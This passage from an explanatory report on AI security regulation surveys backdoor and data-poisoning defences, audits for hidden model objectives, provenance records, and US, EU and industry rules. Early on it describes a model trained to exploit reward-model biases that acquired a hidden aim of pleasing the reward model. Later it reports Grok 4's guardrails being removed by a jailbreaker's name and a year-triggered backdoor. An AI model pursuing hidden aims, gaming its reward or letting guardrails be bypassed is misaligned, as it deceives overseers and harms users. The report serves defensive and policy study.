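A backdoor has a trigger to search for, but a model with a hidden aim may pursue it in almost any conversation. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find a hidden aim. They first trained a model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others that this training had not covered, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

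Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three worked out what it was doing, using several methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not work it out.

This is encouraging, but four teams and one model cannot give a reliable success rate. The contest also included no clean model, so it could not measure how often such teams would wrongly flag one. The audits for Phantom Transfer showed that these false positives are a real problem. A dishonest developer would also choose which training data to hand over.

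The result suggests that regulators should ask for auditors to have access to a model's weights and data as well as the finished product. That access makes it much easier to enforce a rule that the model must have no hidden aims.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a company could remove a backdoor that it cannot detect, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

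Suppose a calculator works with the numbers 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers to 15% of problems, scattered at random. Someone who wants 37 + 45 doesn't ask for it directly. They pick a random number, say 68, and ask for three other things:

1. 37 + 68, which gives 5.
2. 45 − 68, which gives 77.
3. 5 + 77, which gives 82, the right answer.

All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the calculator's answer to 37 + 45 would hardly affect the result, because the process almost never gives the calculator that problem.

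The trick works because addition has a structure that lets one problem be swapped for several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a family that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a structure for judging job applications or writing code. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors had suggested the simpler remedy of adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, but that fails if the attacker's change to the input is much larger than the noise.

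Engineers have also tried to disable backdoors in language models directly, with good results but no proofs. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news report from November, describes three methods:

- The first finds the directions in a fine-tuned add-on that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them. It cut attack success rates from almost 100% to below 10%.
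- The second gives the model a separate block during training, steers the malicious behaviour into it and then switches the block off. In most tests, on four families of models, attack success rates fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
- The third needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender plants several different backdoors in copies of the suspect model, looks for components that all of them change, suppresses those components and briefly retrains the model. This description matches Li and Kim's *Purifying generative LLMs from backdoors without prior knowledge or clean reference* (2026).

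*LoRA-Patch* (2026), another method from the same month, did less well. It adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs. In one comparison, attacks still succeeded 14.79% of the time with this method, compared with 48.80% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data.

Disabling can also go wrong. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines a technique similar to the first on Antipov's list. Applying it only to a model's early layers raised the attack success rate from 60.4% to 70.8%. Such partial treatment also made the model produce the malicious output on 66.7% of clean inputs, up from 8.3%.

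Researchers can report these figures because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A company that treats a suspect model for an unknown backdoor has no trigger to test afterwards. It can say that the treatment usually works on certain kinds of backdoors, but it can't measure whether the treatment worked on this model.

### A property that can be proved

Some protection against poisoning does come with a proof. Using the method in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), the road-sign company would divide its training photographs into, say, 1,000 groups and train a separate model on each. A fixed calculation on each photograph alone determines its group, so adding one photograph never moves another. All 1,000 models then vote on each sign.

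A poisoned photograph lands in one group and can corrupt only one model. Suppose 620 models vote for "stop", 300 for "speed limit" and 80 for other signs. At worst, each poisoned photograph turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. The number that the result can withstand, ignoring ties, is:

(620 − 300) / 2 = 160

An attacker cannot change this answer by adding or removing 160 photographs, whatever the photographs show and however much the attacker knows about the method. Altering an existing photograph counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers only about 80 alterations.

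The company gets such a number for every sign the models read, including signs with a yellow square. The guarantee therefore covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the square would not have fooled models trained on clean data. A car could slow down whenever the vote was close. But the proof assumes the company trains the models honestly and nobody replaces them afterwards.

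The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from a small share of the data. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many items could be added or removed while the system still guaranteed the correct answer for half of the test images.

| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned items withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
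| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |

More models allow a larger margin of votes, but only if each still has enough training data. With 100 groups, each traffic-sign model had about 390 photographs for learning 43 kinds of sign, and the models averaged only 36% accuracy. The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change labels but not photographs. A version for that case withstood 176 changed labels on the traffic signs, with 95.8% accuracy.

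These figures fall well short of what a regulator might want. The invented requirement for road signs allowed the model a 1% failure rate against an attacker with 500 photographs, while this method guaranteed the right answer for only half of the traffic signs against an attacker with 20. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven limit on all such defences. If it is right, splitting the data is already close to the best possible approach, and stronger guarantees will have to come mainly from models that learn from less data.

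### Guarantees for language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the same idea to language models. They divided 50,000 examples of software agents using tools into 500 groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. The voting system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A reply took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the copies in parallel on many processors would remove the delay.

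Choosing a tool, like reading a road sign, means picking from a fixed list of answers, which makes voting simple. Voting on free text is harder because many different sentences can be acceptable. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of several models on people's preferences between answers. With the simplest voting method, the guarantee covered only about the first six tokens of a reply against a single poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. Guaranteeing that poisoning can't produce one particular harmful text is easier, and that guarantee held for at least 20 tokens against a single poisoned example.

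Even these guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies of the tool-using agent came from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could influence every vote. Covering the pretraining data would require pretraining each copy separately too. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, a developer would need at least 500 models, even if they always agreed. Training them need not take much more compute than training one model of the same size, because each would read only a 500th of the text. But each model would probably perform far worse as a result, and every answer would require running all 500.

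### Proved, sampled or argued

The hospital with the treatment chatbot could ask its supplier about several properties, and the kind of answer it can get varies a lot from property to property.

| What the hospital wants to know | Best check available | What the check can give |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the weights since the supplier signed them? | Checksum and digital signature | Proof, if the cryptography is sound and the key is safe |
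| Could a given number of poisoned fine-tuning examples have changed this answer? | Vote among separately trained copies | Proof for that answer, so far only in small models and mostly for short outputs |
| How often does the chatbot get ordinary dosage questions wrong? | Random sample of questions | An estimate with a known margin of error |
| How often would a scanner miss a backdoor? | Trials on models with planted backdoors | An estimate for backdoors like those in the trials |
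| Is there any phrase that makes the chatbot recommend a fatal dose? | Scans, audits and training records | An argument |
| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Audits with access to weights and data | An argument |

Dempsey's objection applies mainly to the last two rows. Those rows list the properties people most want when they ask for a safe model, so a regulator who insisted on proof would have to leave them out. A better course is to accept an argument but specify what it must contain. For the fatal dose, the supplier could report which scanners it ran, how often they find backdoors built by people who knew about the scanners, and whether an independent team had the weights and training data. The hospital could still be wrong, but it would know what evidence it was relying on.

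## Rules about how a model is made

A hospital that cannot get proof that its chatbot has no hidden aim can still ask how the supplier made it, including where the training data came from, who could change the data and what the supplier did to look for poisoned files. Rules that cover such matters are called *process requirements*. They set out how developers must build, document or manage a system, without naming an attack they must stop or a result they must achieve.

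### When nobody can measure the result

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and output. A regulator can require a particular technology (acting), set a result (output), or make the company study its own risks and write a plan to control them (planning). The paper calls the third approach management-based regulation.

They argue that if a regulator can measure results cheaply, it can set a required result and let each company find the cheapest way to reach it. If companies are much alike and their technology changes slowly, the regulator can work out a good method and make everyone use it. If results are hard to measure and companies differ, neither approach works well. It then makes sense to require companies to plan, because they know more about their own risks than the regulator does.

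Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but they cover only a few samples, and some meat has to ship before the results come back. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that make each plant identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records.

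A backdoor is a similar problem because ordinary tests miss it and special tests cover only some possible triggers. AI developers also differ greatly, and their methods change quickly. The case for process requirements is weaker where a regulator can measure the result, such as how often a model refuses dangerous questions.

A badly designed rule can discourage companies from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a company that sees a 10% chance that a review of its operations will uncover a change worth $1 million to it. The company will pay up to $100,000 for that review. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the review will uncover a problem that the regulator would make the company fix for $2 million. The expected value of the review becomes:

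0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

An AI developer that would have to retrain an expensive model if it found a backdoor has an incentive not to look for one. A rule about fixing backdoors should therefore also require developers to search for them, as China's standard for generative AI does.

### Tracing a poisoned file

The voluntary ETSI standard, whose provisions on threats also rely heavily on process, contains detailed rules on records:

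- Developers *shall* keep an audit trail, a record of how they build and manage the system, that covers its models, datasets and prompts.
- They *shall* document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it.
- This documentation *should* include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of the download.
- Developers *shall* release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. These are checksums designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code.

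The standard's reason for the rules on public data is that developers will probably discover poison only after training, "if at all".

An invented case shows how the records help. The road-sign company downloads two million photographs from the web in 2027. In 2030 researchers report that an attacker bought a photography site's expired domain in May 2027 and used it to serve doctored pictures of stop signs. The company can then trace the damage:

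1. It searches its download records for the domain and finds 1,400 photographs.
2. It checks the dates. It downloaded 900 of them before May, when the photographer still owned the domain, so 500 are suspect.
3. It uses the audit trail to find which version of the dataset contained those 500, and which models trained on that version. Two of the five models it has sold did.
4. It tells customers which published hashes belong to those two models. Each customer computes the hash of its own copy and finds out whether it has an affected model.
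5. It examines the 500 photographs, finds the mark they share and tests both models on stop signs with that mark. If the backdoor works, it retrains the models without those photographs.

Nobody at the company had to know about the attack in 2027. The same records would help with a method nobody has invented yet, as long as somebody eventually discovers the attack and reports where it came from.

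But the first two steps depend on the address and time, which ETSI only recommends recording. A company that wrote "photographs from public websites, 2027" could argue that it had met the mandatory provision, yet it could not begin the search. The fifth step also requires the photographs themselves. If the company has deleted its copies, it may find something different at the same address in 2030, and ETSI's suggested minimum does not include a checksum for each file, which would reveal the change. A stronger rule would require the address, the time and a checksum.

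In a separate post on AI integrity, Banerjee suggests a more ambitious use of training records. A company with a complete copy of its training data, and a guarantee that nobody had altered it, could run all of it through the finished model and watch for bad behaviour. If the trigger was in the data, the model would encounter it without the company having to guess what it was. This would take a lot of computing power, and the company might need to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Banerjee also recommends regularly rechecking the hash of a model already in use.

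### What an auditor can check

Records are well suited to auditing because many questions about them have definite answers. The spot check that suits a rule on expired domains also works for provenance records in general. If an auditor picks 300 photographs at random from the training set and finds a correct record for each, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the photographs in the set have missing or incorrect records, by the same calculation as for misread stop signs.

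The auditor should draw the sample from the photographs rather than the log, because a sample of the log would miss any photograph the company never logged. The auditor could also name a website and time how long the company takes to list every model trained on the site's contents.

This kind of test doesn't require the auditor to guess a trigger. But 1% of two million photographs is 20,000, which is more than enough for an attack. Although the sample can show that the company generally keeps good records, it would probably miss an insider who had falsified a few hundred of them.

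The company itself may also falsify records. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that companies have little reason not to, particularly if whistleblowers have no protection. An AI developer could write three years of records in the week before an audit. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to deposit a hash of the log with an outsider every month, since a rewritten log would not match the earlier hashes. A company could still enter false information when it first records an event.

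### Accurate records of bad data

Accurate records don't make the data safe, as the case of the bank's loan assistant showed. An auditor who visited the road-sign company in 2028 would have found the correct address, time and checksum for all 500 doctored photographs.

Banerjee reports that Grok 4, a commercial language model, was trained on public posts from the social network X that were full of Pliny the Liberator's prompts for getting past safety guardrails. Afterwards, a prompt containing little more than Pliny's name was enough to remove the model's guardrails. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. An accurate record that the data came from public posts on X would not have warned anyone of the problem.

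Sometimes the training data contains nothing suspicious, even to someone who knows what to look for. In an experiment that Banerjee summarises, researchers trained a model on data that matched the good Terminator from the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the evil Terminator's aims. The model had learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training data, so running that data through the finished model again might reveal nothing.

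Provenance records are most useful once somebody has a reason to suspect a source. Even with a complete record, a developer still has to decide which sources to trust.

### Do process requirements improve safety?

Food safety results were encouraging, though many plants did not follow the rules properly. Coglianese and Lazer report that after the new rules took effect, salmonella in meat samples fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, illness from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23%. These figures don't separate the effect of the rules from other causes. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44, 42 of which had not fully analysed their hazards.

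The department had inspectors at every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. AI regulators could have the same difficulty, because checking that a developer ran the data filter described in its plan is much easier than judging whether that filter would stop Phantom Transfer.

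Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, tried to measure the effect of such rules on computer security. From the early 2000s, American healthcare and finance companies had to assess their security risks and plan for them, while companies in most other industries did not. States then passed laws requiring organisations in every industry to tell people about breaches of their personal data. Thaw classes these as directive rules because they exempted encrypted data and so pushed companies towards encryption. Healthcare and finance therefore had both kinds of rule, while other industries mostly had only the directive kind.

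Thaw took 2,107 breach reports from American organisations between 2000 and 2010 from a public database that relied on volunteers. Of these, 810 came from healthcare and finance. Reports rose as the new laws spread, then began to fall in about summer 2008. Thaw assumed that all the organisations knew by then that they had to report, and fitted a straight line to each group's reports from then on.

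| Group | Slope of the line | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and finance (both kinds of rule) | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Other industries (directive rules only) | −0.59 | 0.00002 |

Reported breaches fell almost four times as fast in the other industries. Thaw takes this as evidence *for* the planning rules, arguing that healthcare and finance companies had already improved and had less left to fix. He concludes that the combination "may be as much as four times more effective" than directive rules alone.

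That conclusion is much stronger than the data allows. A slow decline could also mean that healthcare and finance companies made less effort. Their decline was also not statistically significant. If there had been no real trend, chance alone would have produced a decline at least that strong about 12% of the time.

The slopes are also not adjusted for the number of organisations. If 100 hospitals cut their breaches from 10 a month to 9, and 400 shops cut theirs from 40 to 36, both groups improve by 10%, but the shops' line is four times as steep. And the healthcare rules required some specific measures, such as a unique name or number for each user, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

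Thaw acknowledges that the database may be biased and that moving the starting date changes the size of the gap, although healthcare and finance always had the shallower slope. The study is weak evidence that planning rules help.

His interviews with heads of security are probably more useful. In The Regulatory Review's *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation*, he writes that companies under flexible rules may not write plans, or may not spend enough to carry them out. Specific rules get managers' attention but can divert staff from more urgent work. One head of security had to encrypt every laptop without extra resources.

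### Twitter's assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to make a planning rule work by ordering assessments at Twitter. The 2011 order also required the company to set up a comprehensive security programme, as Twitter's *Petition to Reopen* (2026) explains. The accounting firm EY did the assessment for 2019 to 2021, which covered the 2020 breach. EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Twitter's Information Security Program* concludes that the programme had operated with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that it protected users' private information.

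Twitter's managers had based the programme on an international standard, added their own criteria and signed a statement that the programme was effective. EY then examined whether that statement was fair. It interviewed staff, watched security measures in operation and inspected documents and settings. It says it did not rely on interviews alone. The public version hides almost all the details of what EY tested, leaving page after page of "No deviation noted." PwC also examined a statement by Twitter's managers for its *Report of Independent Accountants*, which covers the previous two years.

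The breach doesn't prove that EY was wrong, because even good security sometimes fails. Twitter also denied the allegations by Peiter Zatko, its former head of security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* (2022). But assessments of Facebook in 2015 and 2017, also ordered by the FTC, missed the problems that led to the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Dempsey adds that the credit bureau Equifax held a security certificate from a unit of EY when it suffered a huge breach in 2017, and lost the certificate only afterwards. These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often assessments fail.

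Dempsey gives two reasons to expect lenient results. First, the company usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may lose the client immediately after a harsh report, whereas a breach may never follow a lenient one. Second, "assessment" in accounting means an evaluation on a basis the client defines. Zatko told senators that the FTC was "letting companies grade their own homework".

The FTC has since tightened its orders. Its settlement with Drizly, an online alcohol seller, requires assessors to identify the evidence they used and forbids them from relying mainly on managers' statements. Researchers whom Dempsey cites have proposed that governments approve auditors and that companies pay into a common fund so that no auditor depends on a single client.

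### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply process requirements to developers of the most advanced AI models. The laws focus on the most severe harms, such as helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). They therefore don't cover the company that screens job applicants.

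| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

The dates and deadlines for California and New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

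**Security.** The framework is a document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires it to cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". California's law has much the same requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois borrowed many of its core duties from the other two laws.

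The words "internal or external" avoid a problem with the EU AI Act, whose duty to resist "third parties" may not cover a company's own engineers. But the item on weights doesn't cover someone who poisons the training data without touching the weights, or managers who authorise a backdoor. Other parts of the framework might cover the poisoning if it could lead to a catastrophe.

Illinois developers must publish the framework, as well as a report before they release a new or substantially changed model. They regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Employees who raise safety concerns get confidential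 reporting channels and legal protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This should make it riskier for a company to falsify its records.

Campaigners wanted audits in the earlier laws but did not get them. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with laws that rely on companies' own reports. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

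An auditor could fairly easily check whether a developer restricts access to its weights as it promised in its framework, and whether the weights still match their recorded hashes. Judging whether the developer has promised enough is harder. The developer writes the framework and hires the auditor, much as Twitter developed its own criteria and hired EY. If auditors check only whether developers keep their promises, a developer whose framework never mentions poisoned data could pass every year without anyone asking where its training data came from.

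## Rules that combine properties with lists of attacks

A legislature could close that gap by giving developers a general duty to keep their models secure and giving auditors a list of attacks to ask about. Auditors would then have something definite to check, and developers would still be responsible for attacks missing from the list. Dempsey urged cybersecurity regulators to "break away from the prescriptive versus performance-based dichotomy" and combine methods to suit each industry, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Stanford’s Dempsey pushes for reorienting debate over cyber regulation toward measurable outcomes* (2024).

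Regulators and industry bodies already use several such combinations. They differ mainly in who keeps the list and what happens when it is incomplete.

### Smart cards: scoring the easiest attack

The chip in a bank card or passport holds secret keys, and a thief can take their time attacking it with probes and lasers. Laboratories test such chips under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, and the EU now has its own certification scheme based on it, called EUCC. The highest level of testing requires a property, resistance to attackers with "high" attack potential. Experts at chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies supply the list of attacks.

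*Attack potential* is a score for how much effort an attack takes. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, awards points for time, skill, inside knowledge, the number of cards needed and equipment. The laboratory scores each factor once for working out the attack and again for repeating it on another card, assuming the second attacker has the first one's instructions. It adds points if the attack depended on special test cards.

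Here is an invented attack that uses a laser to make a chip reveal a key:

| Factor | Working out the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Shared under a confidentiality agreement: 2 | None needed: 0 |
| Cards needed | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, €10,000 to €200,000: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
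| **Total** | **13** | **10** |

The total is 23. A card's rating depends on the score of its easiest successful attack. A score of 31 or more means the card resists attackers with high potential, 25 to 30 means moderate, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic and 16 to 20 means basic. A card that scores below 16 gets no rating. This card therefore fails at the highest level.

Suppose the maker adds a sensor that destroys the chip when it detects a laser. Working out the attack now takes over a month (5 points) and between 30 and 100 cards (2 points). Repeating it takes up to a month (6 points) and between 10 and 30 cards (2 points). These changes raise the total by 8 points to 31, just enough for the card to pass. The scheme doesn't require a sensor or any other particular defence.

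ENISA's document describes families of attack that laboratories must at least consider, but it says the list is not exhaustive and encourages them to look for others. The laboratory and the certification body agree on which attacks to try. According to slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, such catalogues make evaluations more consistent. The commercial scanning services that tested the fake online shop needed more consistency.

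The card's score can also fall without any change to the card. Once the certification bodies decide that an attack is established, the time and skill that went into inventing it no longer count toward the score. If the improved card lost five points this way, its score would drop to 26 and it would lose its "high" rating. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), a change in threats can lead to a reassessment of an unchanged product. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate, and may issue another with a different scope.

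The weak point is that the official documents change slowly. The experts' version, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, dates from February 2024. National authorities endorsed the EU version in March 2025, and the Commission regulation making it binding took effect on 29 December 2025, 22 months after the experts had finished. ENISA's summary of the changes mentions only a clarification and a new cross-reference. Eurosmart's *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC)*, a smart-card industry paper, calls the updating process "cumbersome" and recommends a web portal instead. But the delay does less harm here than under a closed list, because laboratories can try new attacks in the meantime.

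An AI version would need different factors. On the smart-card scale, a proficient attacker who spent a few days repeating a published poisoning method on an ordinary computer would score 8 points (4 for time, 2 for skill and 2 for equipment). If the method was old, its invention would add few points. Any model open to that attack would therefore get no rating. But the scale gives no points for the difficulty of getting hired as a data contractor, which may be the hardest part of poisoning fine-tuning data.

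A laboratory would also have to attack the training pipeline, not just the finished model. The method is already hard to apply to ordinary software. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, has an expert group working on attack ratings for software, including what to do when a laboratory cannot demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable.

### A duty that follows a changing record

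A rule can also refer to a list that somebody else keeps up to date. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited, and civilian federal agencies must fix the flaws in it. When CISA adds a flaw, the agencies must fix that one too, without anyone amending the rule.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw:

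- It has a number in CVE, the international register of publicly known software flaws.
- There is reliable evidence that somebody has used it, or tried to, in a real attack. A researcher's demonstration does not count.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

In June 2026, a new directive from CISA (2026) made deadlines depend on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case on all four, an agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether an intruder has already broken in. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026.

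The catalogue works because it is short. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that the new one replaces, reported that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws. But they were exploiting 42% of the flaws they used on the day of disclosure and half within two days, so a list of exploited flaws often comes too late for the first victims. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the new directive doesn't cover flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed, or flaws that have no patch.

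Whoever keeps the list can also make mistakes. CISA once removed a flaw from its list because the fix would have broken login certificates at many agencies, and later put it back, according to a CISA notice reposted by Vulners. Listing a flaw also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Only 26% of catalogued flaws were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to a Verizon report cited by Tenable, a company that sells tools for managing such flaws.

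The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital components, uses a broader version of the same idea. From December 2027, products must have no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" when manufacturers put them on the market. The Act names no single list of vulnerabilities, so the duty grows whenever somebody makes a flaw known. A flaw is exploitable if an adversary could use it under practical conditions, even if nobody has, so a convincing laboratory demonstration may be enough. This broader wording leads to more argument over what the manufacturer knew and what counts as practical.

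The EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters for AI because it overlaps with the AI Act. A high-risk AI system covered by both can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, as long as its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Could a poisoned model go on such a list?

If investigators found a backdoor in a popular model on a public sharing site, they could give it a CVE number, like the one given to the backdoor planted in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, in 2024. The CVE entry could identify the model by the checksum of its weights. The remedy would also be fairly clear, since CISA tells agencies to remove products they cannot update.

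Fine-tuning the model changes its weights and therefore its checksum, but many of the fine-tuned versions will still have the backdoor. A company could match its version to the entry only if its records showed which model it had fine-tuned. It would then have to retrain from a clean model, which can cost far more than installing an update.

When poisoned data reaches a company directly, the company is worse off, because nobody else has its model. A useful entry in the list of attacks would then describe the data's source, such as a web domain and the dates it served doctored pictures, so that other companies could search their records for it.

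A technique such as Phantom Transfer could not go on the list, because it is a weakness in how models learn and no vendor can patch it. CISA's rule on evidence would also exclude almost every attack researchers have demonstrated on AI training. Even Pliny's planted text might not qualify, because CISA defines exploitation as running malicious code on someone's system. A catalogue with CISA's conditions would therefore be nearly empty. A register of poisoned models, datasets and domains would still be useful, but only as a supplement to a broader duty.

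### The listed measure or an equivalent

PCI DSS is the security standard for shops that take payment cards. Since version 4 came out in 2022, companies have been able to either do what a requirement specifies or meet its stated objective in another way, which the standard calls the *customised approach*. For example, passwords must normally have at least 12 characters, and the objective is to prevent anyone from finding a password by guessing. A company could keep shorter passwords if it showed that other protections achieved this.

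The company must describe its alternative, analyse the risk and test that the measure works. An assessor, who cannot have helped to design the measure, then devises separate tests for it. Companies that assess themselves cannot use the customised approach, and a few requirements allow no alternative. The industry's standards council updates the listed measures, but companies can use a better measure without waiting for an update.

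The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, from CEN-CENELEC, is looser than the payment-card rule. Principle 3 in its introduction lets a developer use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the developer can justify them in the technical documentation. Unlike the payment-card rule, Principle 3 doesn't require the alternative to work as well as the listed technique. It is stricter in one way, because it doesn't clearly permit a developer who could use the listed technique to switch to a better one. The draft's scope promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and how loose the standard is in practice will depend a good deal on how strict those criteria are.

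The larger difference is who judges the alternative. The company that screens job applicants will assess itself, so it could write and accept its own excuse for not looking for poisoned data. The payment-card industry avoids this by reserving the choice for companies with an outside assessor. The EU could do the same by letting self-assessed developers depart from the list only after an independent review. That would cost small companies money and could create a queue like the one the American pipeline regulator faced when companies sent it more than 380 requests for alternatives.

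### Naming the attackers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security that covers the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter must set a *security goal* that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects.

An appendix then lists security measures, grouped under objectives such as protecting unreleased weights. Signatories must take whatever measures are appropriate to meet the goal, including the listed ones. The list is therefore a minimum, and a company that named a foreign intelligence service in its goal would have to go beyond it. A signatory that departs from a listed measure must use another that achieves the same objective, much as in the payment-card standard.

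This arrangement works well against new techniques, because a goal of stopping insiders still applies when an insider uses a new one. It works less well if a company picks the attackers that are convenient to plan for. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to attack AI training, but the code requires a company to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

The listed measures also mostly aim to prevent theft. Those against insiders include checking training data for signs of tampering, but most of the others control access to the weights. The commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because the thief could get a better model for free, but it doesn't make sense for poisoning, because a backdoor in a mediocre model can still harm everyone who uses it.

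### Testing all year round

All of these designs depend on tests, and companies often run them too rarely. A developer that updates its model every month but commissions one security test a year releases eleven versions without a security test. Healey argued in January 2026 that AI and older kinds of automation now make it possible to test a company's systems with continuous attacks, rather than once or twice a year as traditional testers do. He wants regulators to offer a *safe harbour*, which would let companies that use these methods satisfy or skip particular checklist items.

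Frequent testing would suit some parts of the training pipeline. A developer could add harmless, marked examples of poisoned data to every incoming batch and record how many its filter caught. This costs little because it doesn't require training a model. Testing whether the missed examples would plant a backdoor does, and few companies could afford to do that every day except on a small scale.

Automated testers might also find attacks that nobody has listed, since Anthropic's coding agent came up with the idea behind the Lazarus attack.

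Healey, who sits on the advisory board of a company that sells continuous testing, accepts that most companies lack the resources for the most advanced techniques. He suggests that cloud providers adopt them first and sell them as a service. He also proposes treating experienced companies differently, as the Basel II banking rules did when they let sophisticated banks measure their own operational risks. But the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, replaced that approach in 2017 after finding banks' models too complex and too hard to compare. A regulator that let AI developers design their own tests would need to keep some tests the same for everyone.

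### One clause, three ways

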